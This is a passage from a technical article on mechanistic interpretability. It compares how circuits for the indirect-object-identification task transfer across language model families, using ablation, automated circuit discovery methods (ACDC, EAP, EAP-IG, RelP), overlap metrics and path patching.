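Control heads from the same layers as the candidates still differ from them in other ways. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), a study of vision-language models, adds control heads that put about as much attention on the relevant image as the chosen heads do. In one of four comparisons, these controls closed about 40% of the gap between random heads and the chosen ones. In the other three, they did about as well as random heads. For IOI, the equivalent control would be heads that give the names as much total attention as the candidates do but don't distinguish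 "Mary" from "John".

### Four tasks in three models

*Pattern Selectivity*, published in June 2026, combines attention screens with ablation to test whether circuits carry over between Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Its four tasks are IOI, greater-than, continuing sequences such as days of the week, and variable binding. In variable binding, the model reads where two people live and then must complete "Mary lives in" with the right city.

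Xu selected the top five heads for each task-specific attention pattern and all heads above a threshold for previous-token and induction attention, then removed each set by mean ablation. The figures below are the changes in IOI accuracy in percentage points, with the average and standard deviation for ten matched random sets in brackets.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
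| Previous token (8 or 9 heads) | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction (3 or 4 heads) | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Top five name movers | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| Top five subject-attending heads | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |

Xu concludes that IOI depends mainly on previous token heads in Pythia, subject-attending heads in OLMo and name movers in OLMoE. The ten random sets support the results for OLMo and OLMoE. They also correct an earlier figure for OLMo. Xu had called the effect of the subject-attending heads infinitely specific because the single random set used for comparison had raised accuracy. With ten sets, the effect is 4.8 times the random average.

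The next table gives the most damaging set of heads that Xu identifies for each task and model.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Previous token, −82 | Subject-attending, −32 | Name movers, −18 |
| Greater-than | Attend to the starting year, −69 | No clear drop in accuracy | Previous token, −6 |
| Sequences | Attend to the current item, −38 | Attend to the current item, −81 | Previous token, −58 |
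| Variable binding | Attend to the right city, after filtering, −16 | Previous token, −32 | Previous token, −38 |

In the last row, previous token heads rank first in both OLMo and OLMoE, with effects of −32 and −38. This is an exception to Xu's claim that no two of these twelve cells share the same main type of head at a comparable effect size. Xu also proposes that mixture-of-experts models rely on previous token heads for many tasks, because these heads ranked first on three of OLMoE's four tasks. But on greater-than they led the task-specific heads by only 1.4 points, and one model can't establish a pattern for all mixture-of-experts models.

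#### Five outcomes of an ablation

Xu sorts the results into five types:

| Outcome | What removing the heads does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primary cause | The most damage for that task and model, and at least three times the random average | Name movers in OLMoE on IOI |
| Secondary cause | At least three times the random average, but another set does more damage | Subject-attending heads in Pythia on IOI |
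| Correlate | Little or no damage, although the heads attend as expected | Name movers in Pythia on IOI |
| Interferer | Accuracy rises | Binding heads in Pythia |
| Null | About the same as removing random heads | Sequence heads in OLMoE |

The types are useful because they distinguish more cases than "found" and "not found", but Xu applies the thresholds loosely. Xu counts OLMo's name movers as a partial secondary cause on IOI at 1.8 times the random average, below the stated minimum of three times.

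A "correlate" may also be part of the circuit. This test could have labelled the original name movers in GPT-2 small correlates too, because that model has backup heads. Pythia shows signs of something similar. Removing its name movers alone raised accuracy by 7 points, and removing its subject-attending heads alone lowered it by 33 points. Removing both sets lowered accuracy by 53 points and reduced the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47, so the model gave "John" a slightly higher logit. The name movers seem to matter once the other heads are gone, although the combined ablation has no random control of its own.

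#### When the margin falls but the top answer holds

Removing attention heads can have a large effect that barely shows up in accuracy. Removing the subject-attending heads from OLMoE changed IOI accuracy by less than one point but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. In OLMo, removing the five greater-than heads lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, while the gap between the logits of correct and incorrect years shrank by 1.98, from about 5.0. In both cases the right answer usually still scored highest, but by a much smaller margin. Xu recommends reporting both accuracy and logit difference.

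#### The ablation that raised accuracy by 37 points

On variable binding, Pythia 1B was right only 49% of the time. Xu removed the five heads that attended most selectively to the right city, and accuracy rose by 37 points to 86%. Removing any one of the five raised it by 13 to 23 points.

Xu attributes this to attention sinks contaminating the selection. Four of the five heads attend mainly to the first token on a general test, and Xu suggests that the signal they carry from that token competes with the binding computation. Xu then excluded such heads and selected another five. Removing those lowered accuracy by 16 points.

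The filter didn't work in the other two models. In OLMo, all five binding heads attended mainly to the first token, but removing them one at a time showed that three helped, one hurt and one did almost nothing. The set that replaced them after filtering had no clear effect. In OLMoE, removing the filtered set raised accuracy by 3 points. Xu therefore recommends testing heads individually instead of discarding every head with an attention sink.

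Three details count against the sink explanation even in Pythia:

- The fifth head, 7.2, is an induction head, yet removing it also raised accuracy.
- On these prompts, the five heads gave the two cities at least half of their attention, so they weren't acting mainly as sinks.
- Mean ablation keeps a head's average output. If the signal from the first token is much the same in every prompt, the ablation would have left it in place.

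A simpler possibility is that these heads copy both cities. They gave the wrong city almost as much attention as the right one, 0.20 to 0.34 compared with 0.30 to 0.40. Measuring what each head adds to the two cities' logits would test this.

### Do the three models really use different circuits?

Xu's results show that the same attention screen can find important heads in one model and unimportant ones in another. They are weaker evidence that the models solve IOI in different ways.

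Part of the disagreement comes from using accuracy as the main measure. OLMoE already preferred the right name on 99.6% of prompts, so choosing better between the names could account for at most 0.4 of the 26 points that removing previous token heads added to its accuracy. The same applies to the 7-point rise in Pythia. By logit difference, the measure that the IOI circuit explains, subject-attending heads matter in OLMoE as well, and so in all three models. This is closer to the original hypothesis than Xu's summary suggests.

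The 82-point drop in Pythia is the strongest sign of a real difference. The same ablation left Pythia's greater-than accuracy unchanged, so it didn't simply break the model. But the ten-set controls don't cover any of the previous-token ablations, and Xu doesn't give a logit difference for this ablation. The result also conflicts with Tigges and colleagues' finding of a consistent IOI algorithm across Pythia models. The IOI tests don't screen separately for duplicate token heads, so Pythia may detect the repeated name in another way.

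Fixed cut-offs make the comparison uneven. Five heads are 4% of the heads in Pythia 1B but only 2% in OLMo and OLMoE, and the previous-token sets are larger still. In Xu's induction results for Pythia-410M, removing three heads cut accuracy from 3.7% to 0.85%, but reducing it to zero required removing 11. Removing only five heads can therefore make a model seem to lack a role that it spreads over many. Plotting the damage against the number of heads removed would be fairer.

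Mean ablation can also hide part of the circuit. Xu averaged over ordinary IOI prompts instead of the three-name sentences that Wang and colleagues used, so the average preserves the signal that a name has been repeated. The small effect of removing induction heads may therefore understate their contribution.

The controls are least informative for sequences, where they don't show that the chosen heads are specific to the task in either model. All five of OLMo's sequence heads are in layer 0, and removing them caused an 81-point drop, compared with 57.5 ± 18.1 for random heads from that layer. In Pythia, removing the chosen heads caused a 38-point drop, which is well within the variation for random sets (mean drop 21.0 points, standard deviation 29.5).

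Removing a head can show that the model depends on it, but not where the head's output goes. The subject-attending heads might change where the name movers attend, as in GPT-2 small, or lower the logit of "John" directly. Xu describes OLMo's heads as suppressing the subject but didn't use path patching to distinguish these possibilities. Two models could therefore have the same types of head but different connections, or the same connections but different amounts of redundancy, and these ablations wouldn't reveal the difference.

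## Rerunning automated circuit discovery and comparing the results

If Pythia detects the repeated name with a kind of head that GPT-2 small lacks, a search for heads that resemble name movers will miss it. Automated circuit discovery doesn't need a list of expected roles. It starts from the whole model and a set of prompt pairs, and returns the parts and connections that matter most. A researcher can run the same algorithm on the source and target models, but then has to compare two subgraphs that have no parts in common.

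### ACDC tests one edge at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which automates the patching experiments that Wang and colleagues did by hand.

1. Draw the model as a graph that includes every possible edge.
2. Start at the output and work backwards towards the input.
3. At each node, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with the value from the counterfactual prompt.
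4. Measure how far the model's output moves.
5. If it moves less than a chosen threshold, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
6. Continue until every edge has had its test. The edges that remain are the circuit.

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the most common measure in step 4 is KL divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens before and after the change.

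ACDC is slow because it runs a separate forward pass for each edge. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if each head's query, key and value inputs count separately. When Seth and colleagues compared methods on GPT-2 small, ACDC took 3,322 seconds, including evaluation, and EAP-IG took 87 seconds.

The circuit ACDC finds can also depend on the order in which it tests edges. Suppose either a name mover or a backup head can produce the answer alone. If ACDC tests the name mover's edge first, it deletes that edge because removing it changes nothing. Deleting the backup head's edge would now break the behaviour, so that edge stays. In a second model with the same redundancy, ACDC might test the edges in the opposite order and keep the name mover. The two circuits would then contain different roles even though the models work the same way.

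### EAP estimates every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP), from *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), replaces these separate tests with one estimate. It needs a forward pass on each of the two prompts and one backward pass, which computes gradients. The gradient at a part's input is the rate at which the metric changes as that input changes. For an edge from part u to part v, the score is

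score(u → v) = (u's output on the counterfactual − u's output on the original) · (gradient of the metric at v's input)

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The researcher then keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores.

EAP can't use KL divergence in the usual way because the divergence between the unmodified model and itself is zero, its minimum, so every gradient there is also zero. A researcher who ran ACDC with KL divergence on GPT-2 and EAP with the logit difference on Llama would therefore change both the method and the metric.

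EAP's gradient-based scores can also be wrong when the metric is nonlinear in a head's output. Suppose the metric equals head A's output up to 6 and stays at 6 for any higher output. The head's output is 8 on the original prompt and 4 on the counterfactual, so patching in the counterfactual output lowers the metric from 6 to 4. But EAP gives the head a score of zero, because the metric's gradient is zero when the output is 8.

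### EAP-IG and relevance patching

EAP-IG (the "IG" stands for integrated gradients), from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. If A is 4, 4.8, 5.6, 6.4 and 7.2 at five successive steps, the gradient is 1 at the first three points and 0 at the last two, so the average is 0.6. Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG to find their Pythia circuits.

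Relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) changes the backward pass instead. It replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that divides the output score among the inputs of each layer in turn. RelP computes this coefficient by running an ordinary backward pass but treating some quantities as constants. For an activation function, the constant is the ratio of its output to its input. If we treat the levelling-off in the example as an activation function, this ratio is 6/8.

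| Method | Calculation | Effect of patching head A |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 4 − 6 | −2 |
| EAP | −4 × 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG, five steps | −4 × 0.6 | −2.4 |
| RelP | −4 × 0.75 | −3 |

With more steps, the EAP-IG estimate approaches −2, but each step requires another backward pass. RelP takes the same amount of compute as EAP. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared fast estimates for whole components with activation patching on 100 IOI prompts in eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. For the MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for the plain gradient estimate and 0.956 for RelP. The gains for attention outputs were smaller.

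RelP's standard rules hold the attention weights constant, so the backward pass never reaches a head's queries or keys. RelP therefore assigns no relevance to this circuit's connections from S-inhibition heads to name movers' queries or from previous token heads to induction heads' keys. The rules also depend on the architecture, since the MLP blocks in Llama, Gemma and Qwen multiply two signals and need an extra rule that GPT-2 doesn't.

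### What to hold fixed

Two circuits are comparable only if the researcher used the same method, metric, counterfactual and type of ablation for both. Checking the method's name isn't enough, because EAP-IG can refer to different calculations. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, average the gradients at points between the token embeddings of the two prompts, while Seth and colleagues' published formula averages them at points between two values of the activation at v. Seth and colleagues' library, CircuitKIT, lists a separate "activations" version of EAP-IG, so researchers should record which version they ran.

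The two circuits shouldn't have the same number of edges. A circuit of 1,000 edges is 3% of GPT-2 small but 0.3% of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 386,713 edges counted the same way. Percentages also depend on how the software defines the graph. If each head has a single input instead of separate query, key and value inputs, GPT-2 small has 11,611 edges. Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small but 144 fewer edges, because its heads can't feed the MLP block in their own layer.

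A better rule is to set a faithfulness target, such as 80%, and find the smallest circuit in each model that reaches it. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of edges to all of them, and plot it against size. They use the area under this curve to measure performance, and the area between the curve and 1 to measure distance from the full model. When a circuit is tested in another model, the curve also shows whether its faithfulness only just reaches the target or stays close to 1 as more edges are added.

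Fixing the circuit size can also distort a comparison between methods. Seth and colleagues made every algorithm keep 70% of GPT-2 small's nodes, and ACDC recovered only 21% of the behaviour by patching. They attribute this low recovery to forcing ACDC's variable set of edges into a fixed number of nodes.

### Why the edges can't be intersected

The usual way to compare two sets is the Jaccard index, the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either. It works for two circuits in the same model, but not for comparing raw labels between models, because head numbers are arbitrary. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both have heads 8.6 and 9.9, for example, but if both circuits contained an edge from 8.6 to 9.9, the match would be a coincidence.

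Some summaries of a circuit can be compared across models without matching individual parts, such as its size as a share of the model, the spread of its parts over relative depth, and its mix of heads and MLP blocks. These are easy to compute but easy to misread. The table shows Li and Subramani's EAP-IG circuits for IOI, which contain the top 10% of nodes in each model, averaged over prompts.

| Model | Heads + MLP blocks in the model | Heads + MLP blocks in the circuit | MLP share of the circuit | Share of the model's MLP blocks included |
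|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 208 + 26 | 1.8 + 22.2 | 93% | 85% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 + 28 | 48.2 + 21.8 | 31% | 78% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,152 + 36 | 88.7 + 30.3 | 25% | 84% |

All three circuits include about four fifths of the available MLP blocks (last column), although the fourth column suggests that Gemma does the task with MLP blocks and the other two models mostly with heads. In Gemma, the top 10% is only 24 nodes, and nearly all of them are MLP blocks. In Llama, it is 70 nodes, more than twice the number of MLP blocks in the model, so most of them must be heads.

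The choice of method can reverse the comparison between models. With RelP, heads make up 81% of the IOI circuit in Gemma 2 2B and 60% in Llama-3.2-3B.

Depth profiles have the same weakness. Li and Subramani found that Gemma's EAP-IG circuits are spread more evenly over the layers than those of Llama and Qwen, but a circuit that contains nearly every MLP block has to be spread evenly. Plotting heads and MLP blocks separately is safer. RelP circuits are also later in the model than EAP-IG circuits, perhaps because RelP ignores early heads that act through later heads' queries and keys.

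### Relabelling the nodes by role

To compare the connections themselves, a researcher can replace each head's number with its role and merge any edges that become identical. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) supports this with evidence from one model, GPT-2 small, where it found that heads 3.2 and 4.7 carry closely matching signals in different IOI templates.

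The example below uses seven edges from the GPT-2 small circuit and five from an invented target model.

| Edge between roles | GPT-2 small | Target model |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token → induction | 4.11 → 5.5 | none |
| Induction → S-inhibition | 5.5 → 8.6 | none |
| Duplicate token → S-inhibition | 3.0 → 8.6 | 6.3 → 14.2 |
| S-inhibition → name mover | 7.9 → 9.9 and 8.6 → 9.9 | 14.2 → 17.5 |
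| S-inhibition → logits | none | 14.2 → logits |
| Name mover → logits | 9.9 → logits and 10.0 → logits | 17.5 → logits and 18.1 → logits |

After merging, GPT-2 small has five edges between roles and the target has four. They share three, and six appear in at least one model:

Jaccard = 3 / (5 + 4 − 3) = 0.50

The table is more informative than the score. It shows that S-inhibition heads steer the name movers in both models, but the target model has no induction path for detecting the repeated name, and its S-inhibition head also affects the logits directly.

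Graphs this small often overlap by chance, so an overlap of 0.50 may be less meaningful than it sounds. If the five roles and the logits have a fixed order, there are 15 possible edges between them. A random set of five edges and a random set of four share at least three edges about 8% of the time. A better baseline would draw many random subgraphs of the same size from the target model and relabel them in the same way.

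Three choices can change the score:

- **Nodes without a role.** Most MLP blocks and many heads won't match any role. Dropping them raises the overlap. If GPT-2 small had three more edges through such nodes and the target had five, counting them all as mismatches would lower the score from 0.50 to 3/14, or 0.21. Reporting both figures shows how much of each circuit the roles cover.
- **The type of input.** An S-inhibition head that feeds a name mover's query does something different from one that feeds its value, so the edge label should include the input type.
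- **How heads get their roles.** The roles should come from attention patterns and copying scores. If the researcher calls a head an S-inhibition head because it feeds a name mover, the two graphs are bound to share that edge.

Overlap is also a poor indicator of whether a circuit works. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. On subject–verb agreement, EAP probably failed because it missed one crucial edge, from the input to the first MLP block.

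Seth and colleagues found that contextual decomposition, a method that doesn't use gradients, produced a faithful circuit in GPT-2 small, although its 15 top-ranked nodes included none of the 15 known IOI heads they checked for. But the faithfulness score came from a circuit with 70% of the model's nodes, which could still have contained many of the known heads, so the result is limited evidence that a circuit can be faithful without them.

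### The overlap between unrelated tasks

Li and Subramani's results show why a high overlap may have nothing to do with the task. They studied addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard science questions in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each task, they took the top 10% of nodes on each of 1,000 prompts and defined the circuit as the nodes selected on at least half of the prompts.

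| Two circuits in the same model | Mean Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|
| Random sets with 10% of the nodes each | 0.05 |
| Same task, EAP-IG and RelP | 0.23 |
| Different tasks, both RelP | about 0.38 |
| Different tasks, both EAP-IG | 0.56 |

(The random figure follows from the size of the sets.) A circuit for IOI has more in common with the circuits the same method finds for addition or science questions than with the circuit another method finds for IOI. In one of the Gemma models, the EAP-IG circuits for IOI and Boolean logic were identical.

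Some of the disagreement between the methods may come from how Li and Subramani set them up. Their EAP-IG scores estimate the effect of putting counterfactual activity into the original run, while their RelP scores estimate the effect of putting original activity into the counterfactual run. These effects can differ when model components compensate for one another. RelP's frozen attention weights are another likely cause. The 0.23 therefore doesn't measure approximation error alone, but it does show that using different methods on the source and target models is risky.

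Ablation gave a similar result. Removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With RelP, the gap was 5.4 points overall, but about 13 points in the two Gemma models and almost zero in Llama and Qwen. These figures are from zero ablation. Mean ablation also gave small gaps, of 1.6 and 6.9 points.

Much of the overlap comes from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 nodes, 14 of which were MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads, 15.18, gives 47% of its attention to the names in IOI prompts and 34% to the digits in addition problems. A researcher who saw only the IOI result might well take it for a name mover, a head that copies the remaining name, but its role may be better described as retrieving the relevant item from the prompt.

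Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium shares 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects, and took this as evidence of a common algorithm. Li and Subramani point out that the shared parts might instead be ones that every task needs. They found that removing only the shared nodes reduced accuracy more than removing only the nodes exclusive to one circuit, for every task except addition. Addition's exclusive nodes did seem specific to it, since removing them reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

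The comparison with random parts is less secure. Li and Subramani wanted each random control set to have as many heads and MLP blocks as the circuit, all from outside it. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for IOI contains about 21 of the 26 MLP blocks, which leaves only about five for the control. They don't explain how the control could still match the circuit's number of MLP blocks. The comparisons between tasks don't have this problem because they don't use the random sets.

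#### Using this as a control for a port

The figure of 0.56 measures the overlap of nodes within one model, while comparing relabelled graphs measures the overlap of edges between roles in two models, so 0.56 can't be used directly as a threshold for comparing families. Edges might also be more specific to a task than nodes, which Li and Subramani didn't test. Their experiment suggests a control, which is to compare the IOI graph from GPT-2 small with the target model's graphs for several other tasks as well as for IOI. If the two IOI graphs overlap at 0.50 and the GPT-2 small graph overlaps with the other tasks' graphs at an average of 0.45, the match mostly reflects machinery shared across tasks. If that average is 0.15, the match is much better evidence that the IOI circuit carries over.

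This control needs roles broad enough to apply to other tasks, such as "copies the attended token" instead of "copies the remaining name". Repeating the control without MLP blocks also helps, since they account for much of the overlap.

A perfect score is too much to expect, even from a successful port. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for variants of the same task in the same model shared only 30% to 66% of their top edges on average.

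Building circuits from finer units doesn't solve the problem. When Li and Subramani used individual MLP neurons, the circuits became much more specific to their tasks, and removing a task's own circuit did 27 to 29 points more damage than removing another task's circuit. But only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a typical prompt belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 78% to 89% of the nodes when the units were heads and whole MLP blocks. For IOI, removing the neuron circuit didn't change accuracy.

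### One method on six families

Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG with the same settings on models from six families, for both IOI and the greater-than task. Each circuit kept about 70% of the model's nodes. The table gives the results for IOI. The patching score is the circuit's faithfulness when activations outside it are replaced with counterfactual ones, and the ablation score is its faithfulness when they are set to zero. Stability is the mean Jaccard overlap between circuits found from three different samples of prompts.

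| Model | Patching | Ablation | Compared with a random circuit | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.70 | 2.1 times | 0.80 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91 | 0.54 | 3.4 times | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.35 | 7.2 times | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.2 times | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.80 | undefined | 0.86 |
| Phi-2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 3.2 times | 0.88 |

(The ratio for Qwen is undefined because the random circuit's logit difference was zero or negative.) All six circuits are nearly perfect when judged by patching, but under ablation Gemma's recovers a quarter of the behaviour and Phi-2's recovers all of it. A researcher who used patching for the source model and zero ablation for the target could easily mistake the resulting gap for a difference between families.

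We can't learn much about mechanism from circuits this large. Two random sets that each contain 70% of the nodes have an expected Jaccard overlap of 0.7/1.3, or 0.54, so stability scores of 0.80 to 0.90 are less impressive than they look. Gemma's circuit is also only 1.2 times as good as a random one of the same size.

Seth and colleagues report a patching score of 1.00 for Llama-3.2-1B on the greater-than task but don't give the model's accuracy. The related Llama-3-8B got none of Haklay and colleagues' greater-than prompts right. Faithfulness is a ratio, so a circuit can score 1.00 by reproducing a weak or irrelevant preference.

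The study shows that EAP-IG runs on six model families and gives repeatable circuits within each model. It doesn't report overlap between families, so it leaves open whether they share an IOI circuit.

### Published overlaps between families

Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, do report such overlaps, which they call transfer coefficients. The nodes in their circuits are features of MLP blocks. They match these features between models by how closely the activations correlate, then compute the Jaccard overlap of the edges. From GPT-2 to Llama, the coefficient is 0.68 for modular arithmetic and 0.38 for WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to.

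The paper doesn't specify how strong a correlation counts as a match, or how much random circuits would overlap. With thousands of features to choose from, almost any feature will have some best match. The circuits also leave out attention heads, which matter a lot for working out what a pronoun refers to.

Some of the coefficients are also inconsistent with the paper's own circuit sizes. A Jaccard index can't exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger. For modular arithmetic, Uddin and colleagues list 3,412 edges in Llama-7B and 8,923 in Llama-70B, so the index can be at most 0.38, but they report 0.82. Between GPT-2 medium, with 623 edges, and Llama-7B, the maximum is 0.18. The reported values would be possible only if the matching merged many edges into one, and the paper doesn't describe such a step. These coefficients shouldn't count as evidence that circuits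 carry over between families.

### Comparing models without matching their parts

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) finds a circuit for each of several tasks in one model, then measures how faithful each circuit is on the other tasks. Clustering the circuits by these scores produces a tree in which tasks with similar circuits are close together. Trees from different models contain the same tasks, so they can be compared directly without matching components across models.

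The trees from five models, including several Qwen3 models and Gemma-2-2B, agreed moderately. The distances between tasks in Qwen3-1.7B's tree correlated at 0.70 to 0.76 with those in the trees of the other Qwen3 models and Gemma-2-2B. Agreement didn't simply follow model family or size. This method could show that two models group IOI with the same neighbouring tasks, but the models could still solve it with different heads and connections.

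## Testing the connections between heads with path patching

Ablation did not show whether the heads that attend to "John" in Pythia 1B influence the name movers, as the S-inhibition heads do in GPT-2 small, or lower the logit of "John" directly. Path patching can distinguish these possibilities because it changes only what one head (the sender) passes to another part of the model (the receiver).

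### The algorithm on one connection

In GPT-2 small, S-inhibition head 8.6 feeds the query of name mover 9.9. Testing this connection takes the usual prompt about Mary and John and a counterfactual, here "When Dan and David went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to", in which no name occurs twice. The procedure that Wang and colleagues introduced has four forward passes and a measurement:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store every head's output.
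2. Run it on the original prompt and store every head's output.
3. Run the original prompt again, giving head 8.6 its counterfactual output and holding every other head at its original output. Recompute the MLP blocks and normalisation steps as usual. Record the query that head 9.9 would compute at the final word.
4. Run the original prompt once more with no heads held fixed, but replace head 9.9's query at the final word with the recorded one. Everything after head 9.9 responds normally.
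5. Compare the logit difference with its value in the unpatched run, and average the change over many prompts. Wang and colleagues used more than 200 pairs.

Step 3 holds the other heads fixed because a change in head 7.9 could otherwise reach head 9.9 through head 8.6, making 7.9 seem directly connected to 9.9 even if it weren't. The MLP blocks are not held fixed, so a "direct" path can still run through them.

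The first two passes can be reused for every sender, and each sender needs two more. Testing all 108 heads in the nine layers before head 9.9 therefore takes 218 passes per pair of prompts. The computation required rises quickly with model size. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studies Llama-3.1-70B but uses the much smaller Gemma-2-2B to check whether its findings generalise, because patching the larger model takes so much computation.

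A simplified calculation shows what the patch does to the receiver. Leaving aside normalisation and MLP blocks, head 9.9's query is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model. If head 8.6 contributes s on the original prompt and s′ on the counterfactual, the patch changes head 9.9's attention score for a token t by

(s′ − s) · k_t

where k_t is that token's key. Suppose head 8.6 normally lowers the score of the first "John" from 1 to −1 and leaves "Mary" at 1. If these are the only two words that matter, "Mary" gets 0.88 of the attention and "John" gets 0.12. If the counterfactual contribution has no effect on either score, the patch returns "John" to 1 and each name gets half. The name mover then copies both names equally and no longer helps to choose between them.

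Wang and colleagues identified the four S-inhibition heads by trying each earlier head as the sender. Merullo and colleagues followed the same steps in GPT-2 medium and found three S-inhibition heads (12.3, 13.4 and 13.14). These are 50% to 54% of the way through the model, compared with 58% to 67% in GPT-2 small.

The same connection also helps to explain the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines 137 IOI prompts on which the full model gives the wrong name. The S-inhibition heads respond to context that the published circuit leaves out, such as the object in the sentence, and this alters their signal. When the researchers patched the altered signal into the circuit's name mover queries, with keys and values held fixed, the circuit chose the wrong name on 120 of the 137.

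Effects measured one head at a time may not carry over when two heads change together. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) tested this on an S-inhibition head and a name mover in GPT-2 small. They measured the effect of replacing the name mover's output, first with the S-inhibition head unchanged and then with it altered. The effect changed by a median of only 2.6% of its typical size, and the result held in all eight templates of a second test on 24 new prompts. The S-inhibition head thus changes the name mover's output but barely changes how a given output affects the logits. They treat this result as exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive. The test would need to be repeated in a target model.

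### Choosing between query, key and value

A sender can affect where a receiver attends, through the receiver's query or key, or what it copies, through the receiver's value. Wang and colleagues focused on the name movers' queries because these heads copy whatever name they attend to, and because "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain information about the later repetition of "John". The second reason applies to any model that reads from left to right. But keys can still matter, because *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* found that early processing of the names changes the keys the model uses to retrieve the right one.

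Patching a head's query, key and value inputs together can hide a connection. In GPT-2 small, duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 improve task performance through the S-inhibition heads' values and reduce it through their keys, so the two effects partly cancel.

Researchers can narrow the search by first finding which of the receiver's inputs matters. *A Implies B* (2024) does this for logic puzzles in Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. In Gemma-2-9B, the researchers changed which variable the question asked about. Patching head 19.11's query had a large effect, which fits its role of locating the relevant rule. For head 23.6, only patching the value had a large effect, so this head attends to the same place in both prompts but passes on different information. The three models had the same four types of head, although Gemma-2-27B also had heads for logical operators that seemed to be absent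 or unimportant in Gemma-2-9B.

#### When query heads share keys and values

Grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 use, complicates tests of keys and values but not of queries. According to the documentation for its *transformer_lens.components.grouped_query_attention* module, TransformerLens keeps one set of keys and values per group and expands it only when calculating attention. Replacing a stored key therefore affects every query head in the group.

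*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of vision-language models, patches the keys for a single head in a model where four query heads share each set of keys. Changing the shared keys would normally affect all four heads, so the researchers recompute only one head's attention scores with the new keys and leave the other three heads unchanged.

In a port, patching the shared key measures everything the sender does through it, while patching one head's scores shows which query head uses the information. However, patching one head's scores puts the model in a state it could never reach by itself, because heads in the same group always share keys. It makes sense to test the whole group first and then its members. Patching a sender doesn't cause this problem, because each query head has its own output. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches head outputs for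 this reason.

### The IOI circuit in Pythia

Tigges and colleagues ran the main early test of the IOI circuit in another model family, Pythia. They used EAP-IG, the gradient method for scoring connections, to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of each model's performance. They repeated this at up to 154 points in training, for models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They then used path patching to check whether the circuits contained the roles known from GPT-2 small, leaving out the 70M model because it doesn't learn the task.

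For each step of the algorithm, they calculated how much of the effect on the receiver came from heads with the expected role:

share = total absolute effect of heads with the expected role / total absolute effect of all heads that feed the receiver

| Connection | Test for the sender's role | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers and copy suppression heads → logits | Score above 10% on a test of copying or copy suppression | Above 70% |
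| S-inhibition heads → name movers | Removing the head's position signal lowers the logit difference and moves the name movers' attention from "Mary" to "John" | Generally above 50% |
| Induction and duplicate token heads → S-inhibition heads | Above-average induction or duplicate token score, then manual inspection | Generally above 50% |

These shares stayed fairly stable once the circuit had formed, and they were also high in the larger models. The circuit in Pythia-160M, the model closest in size to GPT-2 small, had no duplicate token heads, while the larger models' circuits did. Pythia-160M therefore lacks the connection these heads form in GPT-2 small, but its induction heads still detect the repetition.

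The evidence is strongest for the S-inhibition heads, which had to show the right effect on both the logit difference and the name movers' attention. The test for induction and duplicate token heads is much looser, because some heads will always score above average. Comparing their share of the total effect with the share from the same number of random heads would show whether it is larger than expected by chance. The shares also use absolute effects, so heads that help and heads that hurt both add to the total.

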